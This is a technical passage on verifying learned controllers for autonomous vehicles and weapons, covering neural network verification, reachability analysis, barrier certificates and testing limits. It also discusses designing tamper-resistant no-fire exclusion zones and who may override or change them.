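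Testing the values of $h$ at sample points would not reveal this. A learned barrier function must itself be verified, which is the subject of *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025). Wabersich and colleagues use learning only to speed up a filter whose exact form they already have, and their formal guarantee covers only the exact form. A designer with both the learned and exact forms could use the network to generate a command, then test it against the exact condition before it reaches the actuators. Checking one inequality is much faster than solving the whole program, and a command that fails the check can trigger the backup controller.

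## Verifying the learned policy itself

Neural network verifiers are programs that calculate what a network's weights allow it to do, something that reading its code doesn't reveal. They can prove that a small network obeys a rule for every input in a range, including inputs that nobody has tested. This doesn't prove that the vehicle stays out of an exclusion zone, which needs different evidence.

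| Claim | Example | Evidence that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network claim | Between 20 and 70 m from the zone, the network never commands more than 11 m/s | Network verification |
| System claim | From any of these starting states, the vehicle under this network never enters the zone | Closed-loop reachability, or a barrier certificate |
| Filter claim | The vehicle never enters the zone, whatever the network commands | A proof about the monitor, the switch and the backup controller |

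The network claim doesn't imply the system claim. A vehicle still travelling at 20 m/s may cross the boundary even though its network correctly commands 11 m/s. The system claim doesn't imply the filter claim either, because it holds only while this particular network is in control, not when an operator steers by hand or after an update replaces the network.

Test runs can't prove any of these claims, but they can put an upper limit on how often the complete system fails.

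### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network turns the distance $d$ to a zone, in metres, into a commanded speed $v$ towards it, in m/s. Its two neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type that outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, d-30), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, d-50), \qquad v = 0.5\,h_1 - 0.5\,h_2.$$

The rule to prove is that $v \le 11$ for every $d$ from 20 to 70.

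One method is case splitting. Each neuron is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula, and its maximum is easy to find.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Distances where this happens | Commanded speed | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | 20 to 30 m | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 30 to 50 m | $0.5(d-30)$ | 10 m/s |
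| On | On | 50 to 70 m | 10 | 10 m/s |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

The maximum is 10 m/s, so the rule holds at every distance in the range. But the number of cases doubles with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network instead of listing the cases. Here $h_1$ lies between 0 and 40 and $h_2$ between 0 and 20, so $v$ is at most 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 0 = 20. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because it combines the largest $h_1$, which occurs at 70 m, with the smallest $h_2$, which occurs only up to 50 m.

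A better bound keeps track of how each neuron depends on $d$. Over the whole range, $h_1 \le 0.8(d-20)$ and $h_2 \ge 0.8(d-50)$, so

$$v \le 0.4(d-20) - 0.4(d-50) = 12.$$

This bound is still slightly too high. Splitting the range at 50 m, where the second neuron turns on, lowers the bound to 10 in both halves and proves the rule with two cases instead of four. The most successful current tools use this combination of bounding and splitting, called branch and bound.

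If the rule had been $v \le 9$, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as $d = 50$, where the network commands 10 m/s. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once.

### From days to minutes on ACAS Xu

Reluplex was the first verifier to handle a realistic controller, as earlier tools had managed networks with only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*, 2017) applied the verifier to a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system whose compressed networks served as an unverified controller in the F-16 simulations described earlier. The prototype consisted of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. Together they took up less than 3 MB and replaced a lookup table of over 2 GB.

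Each network takes as input the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

Reluplex puts off case splitting as long as possible. It writes the network as linear equations and searches for an input that breaks the rule, while letting some neurons temporarily have impossible outputs. It then repairs these neurons one by one, and splits a neuron into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that once Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds determined whether each of the others was on or off.

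| Rule | Networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time |
| In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved |
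| Six further rules, each about a particular situation | 1 for each rule | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 ran out of time |

The 35 refutations were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away. The developers accepted this, so the rule was stricter than they needed. The other refutation exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A person therefore has to decide whether each refutation shows a fault in the network or in the rule.

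The 41 proofs of the first rule took about 110 hours in total. The same networks are now a routine test in an annual competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The competition includes 186 questions about ACAS Xu, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools answered all of them, proving 139 rules and refuting 47. They ran on machines with graphics processors, so part of the speed-up comes from hardware.

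The winning tool in the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The smallest networks had a few hundred parameters, and the largest, an image classifier, had 138 million.

A proof about a larger network doesn't necessarily establish more. For most image networks, verification tools tried to prove that the label stays the same when the pixels of one given image change slightly, for example by 1/255 of the brightness range. The best tool settled only 38 of 60 hard cases of this type. Even a complete set of such proofs wouldn't show that a network recognises hospitals, because nobody can write down the range of pixel values that covers every picture of a hospital.

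One way around this is to attach a second network that generates pictures from a few numbers, and to verify the two together. In a vehicle example from the competition, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and the other network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools settled 20 of 21 questions. But the proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce, and those may not include a smoke-covered roof.

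Verification is therefore realistic for a policy that moves or points a weapon using a few numerical readings, if its network is no larger than those described earlier for satellites. Verification can't yet show that a camera-based policy selects only lawful targets.

### The network and the vehicle together

Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the network's advice avoids a collision. A later benchmark shows why this is a separate question. In it, an aircraft descends towards another about 130 ft below and must stay more than 100 ft from it vertically, while nine small networks advise the pilot once a second for ten seconds. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results from several verifiers. If the pilot always chooses the middle permitted acceleration, the aircraft stays clear at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5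 ft/s but comes too close at 25.5 and 28.5 ft/s. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, only the 19.5 ft/s descent is safe. The networks are the same in every case, so no rule about their outputs alone could have separated the safe cases from the unsafe ones.

Closed-loop reachability answers the system question by following all possible states at once:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the vehicle might begin in.
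2. Bound the commands that the network could give anywhere in this set.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a larger set that contains every state the vehicle could pass through before the next command.
4. Check that this set misses the exclusion zone, then repeat from the states possible at the time of the next command.

Each set contains at least every state the vehicle can reach, so if a set doesn't overlap the zone, the vehicle can't be in the zone either. If the set does overlap the zone, the result is usually inconclusive, because the vehicle may not be able to reach any of the states in the overlap.

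The sets can grow very quickly. Suppose a vehicle is up to 1 m to either side of its intended line, and its network corrects half of the error $x$ at every step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\,x_k.$$

The true error halves at every step. But if the verifier stores only ranges, it subtracts a correction of between −0.5 and 0.5 m from an error of between −1 and 1 m and gets a new error of between −1.5 and 1.5 m, because the ranges don't record that the correction always points back towards the line. The computed range then grows by half at every step.

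| Step | True maximum error | Computed maximum error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 4 | 6 cm | 5.1 m |
| 8 | 4 mm | 25.6 m |

With a zone 20 m from the line, the proof fails at step 8, when the vehicle is really within 4 mm of the line.

Verifiers can limit this growth by storing formulas that relate the command to the state, as in the improved bound for the two-neuron network. They can also cut the starting set into pieces and follow each separately. With 100 pieces, the calculation above would last for 11 more steps. But 100 pieces in each of four dimensions make 100 million pieces in total, so splitting alone requires too much computation.

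The largest test problem in the report by Sasaki and colleagues is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. It starts anywhere within 0.4 m of a central point in each direction, with some uncertainty in its speed, and has to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds. A simpler problem more closely resembles an exclusion zone, because a robot with four state variables has to reach its goal in six seconds without touching a square obstacle.

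| Verifier | Quadrotor, 5 s | Robot, ordinary training | Robot, training for robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORA | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved in 3,466 s | Proved in 135 s | Proved in 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Undecided | Not proved | Proved in 7.6 s |

CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor. JuliaReach could prove the result only for a starting range one hundredth as wide.

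The robot results suggest that developers should plan for verification before they train the policy. The controller that was easier to verify was trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single states, and verifying it with CORA was about 180 times faster.

These proofs cover much less than a weapon's mission. No controller in the benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons, and the longest problem that any tool solved in full covers 20 seconds. A 40-second spacecraft docking problem with only four state variables remains unsolved, although the controller appears to work in simulation. If the set of states the vehicle could end in lies inside the set it started from, the same argument can be repeated and the proof holds indefinitely. This doesn't work if the set keeps growing.

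The result also depends on the assumed timing. Three verifiers proved that one controller swings a pendulum into its target range in time when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, modeled the updates as continuous, and in its analysis the same controller misses the target. A proof for one update rate therefore doesn't cover a processor that runs at another, even a faster one.

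### Certificates that a network proposes

A barrier certificate can avoid the growing sets, because it requires a check of only one step. Let $\pi(x)$ be the policy's command in state $x$ and $f$ the vehicle's motion over one step. A certificate is a function $B$ with these properties:

- $B(x) \ge 0$ in every starting state.
- $B(x) < 0$ in every forbidden state.
- If $B(x) \ge 0$, then $B\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) \ge 0$.

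The vehicle starts where $B$ is not negative, and no step can make $B$ negative, so it never reaches a forbidden state. This condition is stricter than the one for a control barrier function because the policy's own command must be safe. A control barrier function requires only that some safe command exists, since the filter can then choose it.

Finding $B$ by hand is often too hard, so developers train a second network to approximate it. That network may be wrong, so a verifier then checks the three properties for every state. If the check fails, the verifier returns a state that violates one of them, and the developers can add that state to the training data and retrain the network. A verifier can find faults that sampling would miss, such as the small ripples in a learned barrier function described earlier.

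Ladner and colleagues include 12 such certificates in the competition, for systems with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that the certificate excludes every forbidden state and that the controller never leaves the certified region. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. Some certificates had only initial training while others had been fine-tuned, so the refuted ones may be unfinished. Even so, a trained certificate is not evidence until someone has verified it.

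The verifier also needs a model of the vehicle in a form it can analyze. Another of the competition's problems, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor, replaces the equations of motion with a small neural network. A proof then applies to this approximation, and someone must still bound the difference between it and the real aircraft.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Proofs about a network usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If a network's true maximum output is 10 m/s, a flight computer may produce 10.000001 and break a proven 10 m/s limit. The order in which a processor adds numbers can also change the last digits, so the network may behave slightly differently on the vehicle than on the machine used to verify it. A sensible precaution is to prove a somewhat stricter limit than the one required.

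The verifier, Reluplex, also rounds its calculations, and the errors can accumulate over the millions of arithmetic steps it may perform on one problem. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 main steps and recalculated the equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They said this increased confidence in the results but didn't guarantee that they were correct.

Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only if a small tolerance was allowed. The organisers could therefore count both one tool's proof of a rule and another tool's refutation of it as correct. In 2026 they recomputed every counterexample in a fixed software environment. They did not penalise a counterexample that failed by less than 0.0001, but no longer let it overturn another tool's proof.

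Bugs are a more serious problem. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Another tool, SobolBox, may report that a rule holds after searching only a sample of inputs. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. This is a good result, but the competition records and penalizes a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

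For a weapon, agreement between two independently written verifiers would be better evidence than a result from one. It would be better still if a verifier wrote out its proof so that a much simpler program could check it. Ladner and colleagues call proof checking of this kind a longer-term goal for the competition.

### How much clean test runs show

If a system violates its limit with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the results leave plausible at 95% confidence:

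$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 10,000 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.0003 per run, or three in 10,000. Testers who see one violation in 10,000 runs can claim only that the rate is below about 0.00047. To show a rate below one in a billion, they need three billion clean runs.

Katz and colleagues mention an earlier certification method for collision avoidance that used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all the encounters had been independent and without a failure, the true failure rate could still have been two in a million. Running 10,000 random tests would have only a 1% chance of revealing a fault that affects one input in a million, whereas a verifier that completes its search will find the fault however few inputs it affects.

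The runs also have to be independent and drawn from the conditions of actual use. Ten thousand simulated flights over the same ten maps provide much less evidence about an eleventh map than the formula implies. If no test included fog, the bound doesn't apply in fog. The bound also holds only if conditions arise at random, and an enemy may look for the ones in which the policy fails.

Flight tests have one advantage over proofs about the network because they also include the real brakes and processor and any wiring mistakes.

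### Proving the filter instead

Collins Aerospace, describing a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, notes that civil aviation certification expects developers to completely specify and verify a component's correct behaviour before operation. This may be impossible for a large learned policy, so the alternative is to verify the small filter that overrules it.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA verified the switching filter described earlier. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and treated the learned controller as a black box. Their general rule formalizes the induction given earlier. The system must start safe, stay safe between the monitor's checks, and always leave the backup able to take over.

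None of these conditions involves the network's weights. Slagel and colleagues assume physical limits on the vehicle, such as a top speed, so "whatever the network does" means whatever it can make the vehicle do within those limits.

In one example, a drone must not get too close to another drone ahead of it. Slagel and colleagues found that their proof worked only if the monitor checked the distance often enough. Under their condition, the monitor must check at least every 2.5 seconds for a drone that can fly at 10 to 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s².

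But their printed formula for when to switch seems to contain a mistake. It gives a smaller safety margin when the monitor checks less often, although the drone can then travel further before the monitor reacts. For checks every half second, the formula gives a margin of 12 m beyond the required spacing. A drone closing the gap at 10 m/s would travel 5 m in that half second and another 12.5 m while braking, so it needs 17.5 m. This is probably a misprint, since a theorem prover should have rejected the shorter margin. But an engineer who copied the formula would set the margin 5.5 m too short, so verification has to cover the version that runs on the vehicle.

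Collins Aerospace and its partners also demonstrated a run-time monitor on a platform for aircraft taxiing. They simulated a defect in the learned component, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This was one demonstration with a known defect, so it illustrates the approach but provides little evidence of its reliability.

The main objection to relying on the filter is that a poor policy will trigger it often, and each intervention has some chance of failing. Suppose one intervention in 100,000 fails, for example because of a brake fault. A policy that needs 100 interventions per flight will produce one expected violation in 1,000 flights. A policy that needs one intervention per 100 flights will produce 0.0001 over the same number of flights. The filter and its proof are identical in both cases, so the 10,000-fold difference in expected violations is due entirely to the policy.

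This is a good reason to demand a competent policy, but not to require proof that the network is correct. Developers need to know how often the policy triggers the filter, which ordinary testing can measure. Ten thousand runs are far too few to show that violations are as rare as one in a billion, but they are plenty to distinguish 100 interventions per flight from one intervention per 100 flights.

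Multiplying the failure rates of the policy and the monitor is valid only if their failures are independent, which they aren't if both use the same satellite receiver. Test flights with working receivers would not show how the system responds to a false signal, and a better policy network might not help, since it would receive the same false position.

A proof about the network also does not cover commands from an operator or another software mode. A filter low in the control chain does check those commands, so the filter should enforce the hard constraint. Verifying the network as well is useful where the network is small enough, because it can rule out some of the situations in which the filter would have to act.

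### What survives retraining

Retraining changes the network's weights, and even a small change can alter its behaviour where no change was intended. Evaluators then have to determine which of the earlier verification evidence still applies.

| Evidence | After retraining | What developers have to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof about the network's outputs | No longer applies | Run the verifier again with the same rules |
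| Closed-loop reachability | No longer applies | Recalculate the sets, possibly with more pieces |
| Barrier certificate | May or may not still hold | Check the old certificate against the new policy, and train a new one if it fails |
| Clean test runs | The count returns to zero | Test the new policy on fresh runs |
| Proof about the filter | Still applies if the vehicle, sensors, filter and backup are unchanged | Measure again how often the policy triggers the filter |

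For a network like those in ACAS Xu, repeating the proofs takes at most six hours, at 116 seconds for each of the 186 questions. But the new network may violate a rule that the old one satisfied, or it may be harder to verify, in which case the tool might not finish in time.

Test results are harder to renew. If developers retrain a policy on the 20 scenarios it failed and then rerun those 20, success shows only that the policy has learned those scenarios. The $3/n$ bound requires new runs that were not used in training. A developer who updates a policy every week and can complete only 1,000 realistic runs between updates cannot show a violation rate below about 0.3% by testing alone, however long the programme runs.

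## Keeping the limit beyond the reach of operators, modes and updates

A proof about a filter stays valid when developers retrain the policy, but it doesn't apply once somebody switches the filter off. The gun at Lohatla had computerised boundaries, but they didn't work in the manual mode its crew was using. To build a limit that nobody can set aside, designers have to decide what the limit is connected to and who can write to its memory, as well as how it calculates distance.

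### A separate processor

If the limit runs on the same computer as the policy, a fault in the policy can disable the limit. The policy might use so much processing time that the zone check comes too late, or a policy update might overwrite part of the limit by mistake. A separate processor with its own memory and power supply prevents both.

The limit can still act too late if its own calculations take too long. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, put a virtual fence around a small indoor drone that a person steered with a game controller. They regarded the person's commands as no more predictable than a machine learning algorithm's, so the filter treated them the same way. A general-purpose logic solver checked each command, but they could not establish the longest time a check might take. They therefore reserved the end of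 each time slot for a small piece of verified code that issues a default command, in this case to hover. In a 20 ms slot, for example, the solver might get 18 ms and the default command 2 ms. When the solver took too long, the drone hovered and stayed inside the fence.

The solver's late answer still arrives in a later slot, and de Niza and colleagues let the designer decide what to do with it. If that answer is a release permission, the limit should discard it. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m in half a second, so a permission calculated from a reading that old applies to a place 10 m behind the vehicle.

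A separate processor doesn't help against errors that both computers share, such as a false satellite signal or a mistake in the specification.

### One path to the actuators

Yu and Scheidegger recommend that a single onboard safety controller be the only component that commands the vehicle's brakes and steering. A remote service may send it a new boundary or a request to stop the vehicle, but the controller checks the request and issues the command itself.

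For a weapon, the same rule has to cover the firing circuit. An engineer can test this by drawing every connection through which a command could reach the circuit, then erasing the limit's switch. If any path remains, somebody can bypass the limit and fire. The old turret guns that crews could fire by percussion would fail this test.

If no path bypasses the limit, it covers the policy, the operator's joystick and the remote link, even if an enemy has taken over that link. This result depends on the drawing being complete, and the drawing won't show a test connector that a technician added last month. Some movements also need no command, so a vehicle whose parking brake fails on a slope can roll into a prohibited zone even when the limit controls every actuator.

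### No mode input

Let $p$ be the vehicle's position, $a$ the aim point and $Z$ the stored zones. The limit's part of the release permission is then a function

$$F = g(p, a, Z).$$

If designers also feed in the software mode $m$, the function becomes $g(p, a, Z, m)$, and they must show that it protects the zones for every value of $m$. Ten on-off settings make 1,024 combinations, and a single unchecked one can leave a zone unprotected. If $m$ cannot affect the limit, the proof covers every mode, including any added later.

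A mode can still affect the limit through its other inputs. Training software may replace the real position readings with simulated ones, and the limit would then calculate a permission for the wrong location. The limit therefore needs its own direct connections to the sensors. Crews also need a way to train without switching the limit off, for example by removing the live ammunition.

### Signed and versioned zone data

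The limit has to accept new zone data, and a digital signature identifies who issued it. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a number from the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the number, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If someone moves even one corner of a zone after the file is signed, the check fails and the limit rejects the file.

An old list still has a valid signature after a new one replaces it, so each list also needs a version number, and the limit should accept only a list with a higher number than the one it holds. If a new list turns out to be wrong, the office that keeps it has to issue a corrected list with a higher number, because the limit will reject the old version.

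A signature shows where the data came from but not whether they are right. The databases that put the Chinese embassy in Belgrade at its old address could have had valid signatures. Someone may also steal the signing key or pressure the person who holds it. Requiring signatures from two separate organisations makes both harder.

Adding a zone to a firing limit generally needs less protection than removing one, because it can only shrink the envelope. However, an enemy who could add zones could disable the weapon. In a movement limit, a new zone can appear directly in front of a vehicle and leave it with no permitted command. The movement limit should therefore check that the vehicle can still avoid a new zone before accepting the data, and alert the operator if the vehicle can't.

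### Seals and logs

None of these measures stops a technician with enough time and the right tools. A broken seal on the limit's housing shows that somebody has opened it. A log can reveal changes to the software if each entry contains a checksum of the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. Hobbs and colleagues list a simpler log among the requirements for Auto GCAS, which must record data about every automatic recovery.

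Seals and logs protect people only if someone inspects them before the weapon fires. A one-way attack drone usually destroys its log, so the crew has to do this inspection before launch. The limit can calculate a checksum of its software and zone list for the crew to compare with the published value. It can also withhold permission when a seal sensor detects that the housing is open.

### No permission when the limit fails

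The weapon should be unable to fire if someone cuts power to the limit to remove it, or if the limit's processor crashes. It is safer for the processor to signal permission with pulses that it has to keep producing, and for a switch to open when the pulses stop, than to use a steady voltage, which stays on if the processor freezes while it is on. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related monitor that checks for missing "heartbeat" signals from other components. They also mention filters that stay in their backup state after a fault until a person supervises a restart. For a weapon, that restart should take place after the mission.

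If the weapon can fire only when a working limit permits the shot, no one has a reason to disable the limit in order to fire. But a failed limit also disables the weapon, so the hardware has to be reliable. Requiring a second limit to permit each shot as well would guard against one limit wrongly permitting it, but the weapon would then be unusable whenever either limit failed.

The default for movement has to be an action rather than inaction, and that action can be wrong for the place. An emergency landing, for example, is a sensible default over a field but not over a river. TII's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* describes a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 of them tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River, and the operators lost almost 350.

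### Who may change the limit

Every limit has an author, and the author must be able to correct it. Hospitals move, and software has bugs. "No one can override" therefore always means that no one can do so during a mission. Between missions, authority could be divided like this:

| Who | What they may do | When | With whose consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned policy | Nothing | Never | – |
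| Operator | Withhold fire or add a temporary no-fire zone | At any time | Nobody's |
| Commander | Cancel the mission or use a different weapon | At any time | Nobody's |
| Office that keeps the no-strike list | Add or enlarge a zone | Between missions, and for no-fire zones also during one | Its own signature is enough |
| The same office | Remove or shrink a zone | Between missions, after a waiting period | A legal adviser outside the commander's unit also signs |
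| Technician | Replace the limit's hardware | In a workshop, with no ammunition loaded | An inspector repeats the tests and fits new seals |
| Manufacturer | Change the limit's software | Between missions | A safety authority tests the change and also signs |
| Government | Withdraw the limit altogether | Outside operations | Whoever national law requires |

The scheme depends on what counts as a mission. A drone's flight may last 40 minutes, but a warship can be at sea for six months, which is too long to go without updating a no-strike list. Designers can instead tie changes to a physical state, such as an open connector in the firing circuit, so that a zone can be made smaller only while the weapon can't fire.

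That still lets a commander land a drone, have a zone removed and relaunch the drone ten minutes later. If removals took effect only after a waiting period of, say, 24 hours, the commander couldn't use one for the attack that prompted the request. The wait would also keep a wrongly drawn zone in force for another day.

A rule can also require two consents without any device to enforce it. On 6 May 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a rule on drone-free zones over critical infrastructure, according to Crowell & Moring's *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026). In the stricter kind of zone, an operator would need approval from both the FAA and the agency that sponsors the zone. The FAA would enforce the rule through penalties and Remote ID, a signal that lets the authorities trace a drone's operator, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils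 New Rule*. These can deter or help punish an operator, but they don't physically stop a drone from entering the zone.

### A limit that its maker removed

In 2013, the Chinese company DJI introduced geofencing software that kept its consumer drones out of restricted zones around places such as airports and prisons. On 13 January 2025, it began turning these zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones" for most of its drones in the United States. Pilots now see an alert near such a zone and can bypass it (The Droning Company, *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones*, 2025). In Yu and Scheidegger's terms, the change replaced an active fence with a passive one.

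Operators installed the change by connecting the flight app to the internet and pressing "Update". DJI (2025) said that the feature had always been voluntary, that aviation authorities now publish their own maps and can identify drones in flight, and that the operator bears final responsibility. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier.

AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that the timing gave reason for scepticism, because the announcement came ten days after a US government notice that prepared the way for a ban on DJI drones. DJI denied a political motive. Five days before the change, a DJI drone had collided with a firefighting aircraft in California. The collision is weak evidence for or against geofencing, because the aircraft's path appears to have been outside the temporary restrictions then in force.

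DJI had never promised a hard constraint, but its update shows why a weapon's manufacturer shouldn't be the only one to sign changes. Secure hardware that checks signatures would still have accepted the update, because DJI would have held the signing key. If changes also required a key held by the safety authority, such an update would need the authority's approval. No key will stop the government that owns the weapons from removing the limit, but a formal decision to remove it is harder to hide than the use of a switch.

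### Overrides in existing machines

A battle short is a switch that lets a crew keep equipment running when a safety device would otherwise shut it down. The name comes from bridging, or shorting, the fuses before combat. *Battle Short Mode of Operation* describes how the switch bypasses the overheating cut-out on some military computers. On a US Army 200 kW generator, the operator has to start the engine with the battle short off, then lift a cover to turn it on.

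According to *TM 9-6115-730-10*, the generator's manual, the battle short overrides everything except the overspeed device, the short-circuit devices and the emergency stop. The radar system generator described in *TM 9-6115-669-13&P* keeps running despite faults in oil pressure or temperature but still shuts down for an overload or a wrong frequency. The designers presumably thought that running on with the faults that still cause a shutdown would soon leave the crew without usable power. Even an emergency override can therefore leave some limits out of the crew's reach, and an exclusion zone could be one of them.

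Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-avoidance system, gives the pilot more authority. In the early test programme, pilots could always steer against the automatic recovery. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, a wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of height. The testers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull the nose up further, and could deactivate the system with a paddle switch or by pushing the stick with 19 lb of force.

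During a recovery by Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, a startled pilot can no longer spoil the manoeuvre with a slight movement of the stick, but a pilot who decides to end it still can, using a paddle. An exclusion zone that no operator can override would need the stick lockout without the paddle. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn Auto GCAS off helped pilots to trust it, so leaving out the paddle may make operators less willing to use the weapon. Pilots can also choose between a normal setting and one with minimal safety buffers for low flying. For an exclusion zone, such a setting would amount to an override if it reduced the buffer below the distance the vehicle needs to stop.

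Airbus airliners go further than the F-16 by giving the pilot no paddle to override their stall protection. In normal operation, the flight-control computers limit the angle at which the wing meets the air, however hard the pilot pulls on the sidestick, because too large an angle stalls the wing. But when the computers detect certain faults, they drop to a simpler control law that lacks some protections, and the crew can switch individual computers off.

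Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of weapons that the people handling them can't arm on their own authority. As publicly described, a coded lock prevents a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code, which a higher authority holds. Procedures also require two people for critical steps. These measures constrain the crew but not the authority that can release the code. An exclusion zone built on this principle would open whenever someone sent the right code, even if headquarters sent it by mistake or an impostor had obtained it.

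| Design | Who is mainly at risk without the protection | Who can set it aside in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battle short | The crew and its equipment | The crew, except for a few protections |
| Auto GCAS | The pilot | The pilot |
| Airbus protections | Everyone on board | Nobody through the sidestick, but the computers drop some after faults |
| Coded lock on a nuclear weapon | People far from the crew | The authority that holds the code |
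| Exclusion zone without overrides | People in the zone | Nobody during a mission |

Crews mostly get an override when they bear the risk themselves. A pilot who turns off Auto GCAS risks his own life and usually has a good view of the ground, whereas patients in a hospital have no say in whether a gunner turns off the exclusion zone around it. This is a good argument against copying the F-16's override paddle, but it doesn't show that the limit will always be right.

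### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. One of its three air data units had begun to send false values. The Australian investigators' summary, *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), concludes that the unit probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. Some of these false values made the wing's angle to the air look dangerously large.

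The computers compared all three units, and the other two were working normally. If one of the two main readings differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the stored value, they could accept the false reading.

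The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about two seconds, and the aircraft fell about 150 feet, according to the full ATSB report. The aircraft threw unrestrained passengers against the ceiling before it responded normally. Within three minutes it pitched down again, less severely, and soon afterwards the computers switched to the simpler control law for the rest of the flight. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

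Here an enforced limit clearly did harm, and the person it overruled was right. But the ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and it considered a worse outcome very unlikely. It also noted that Airbus then redesigned the software. If the protections prevented even a few stalls in that time, they were probably worth keeping.

The 28 million hours are less reassuring for weapon designers. A thousand drones that each fly 100 hours a year would need 280 years to accumulate them, so a fault this rare could stay hidden for the fleet's whole life. Peer review, simulation and testing all missed the Airbus fault before the aircraft entered service. A weapon's limit is also more likely to receive false data than an airliner's, because an enemy has a reason to send it.

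### Shots that the limit wrongly forbids

A limit can also do harm even when its data is perfect. Suppose soldiers come under fire from the roof of a hospital, and the only weapon that can reach the roof has a hard exclusion zone around the building. The self-defence exception in US doctrine would let them return fire, but the exclusion zone would prevent it, and some of them might die as a result.

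The limit applies only to the weapon that contains it. The soldiers may still be able to withdraw, use smoke or fire a rifle that people fully control. These options make the limit less of a disadvantage, but they don't help an outpost that has only the learned weapon.

Another problem is that an absolute limit would still protect a hospital after it had lost its protection under the law of war. A hospital can lose that protection if a force uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, such as storing weapons for an attack. The attacker must normally give a warning first, with a reasonable time to comply where appropriate, and must still weigh the expected harm to the patients.

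This second problem is easier to solve, because warning and waiting already take time. The office that keeps the no-strike list can use that time to review the evidence and sign a new list. A 24-hour wait might be too long in some cases, and the commander would then have to use another weapon or lose the opportunity. Self-defence leaves only seconds, so no procedure for changing the list can help.

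### What an override lets in

An override designed for these emergencies can also be used at other times. A commander can order an operator to use it, and an operator who refuses may face punishment. If the weapon has no override, the operator cannot carry out such an order. The warnings that commanders reportedly set aside before the Minab strike were vulnerable to the same pressure.

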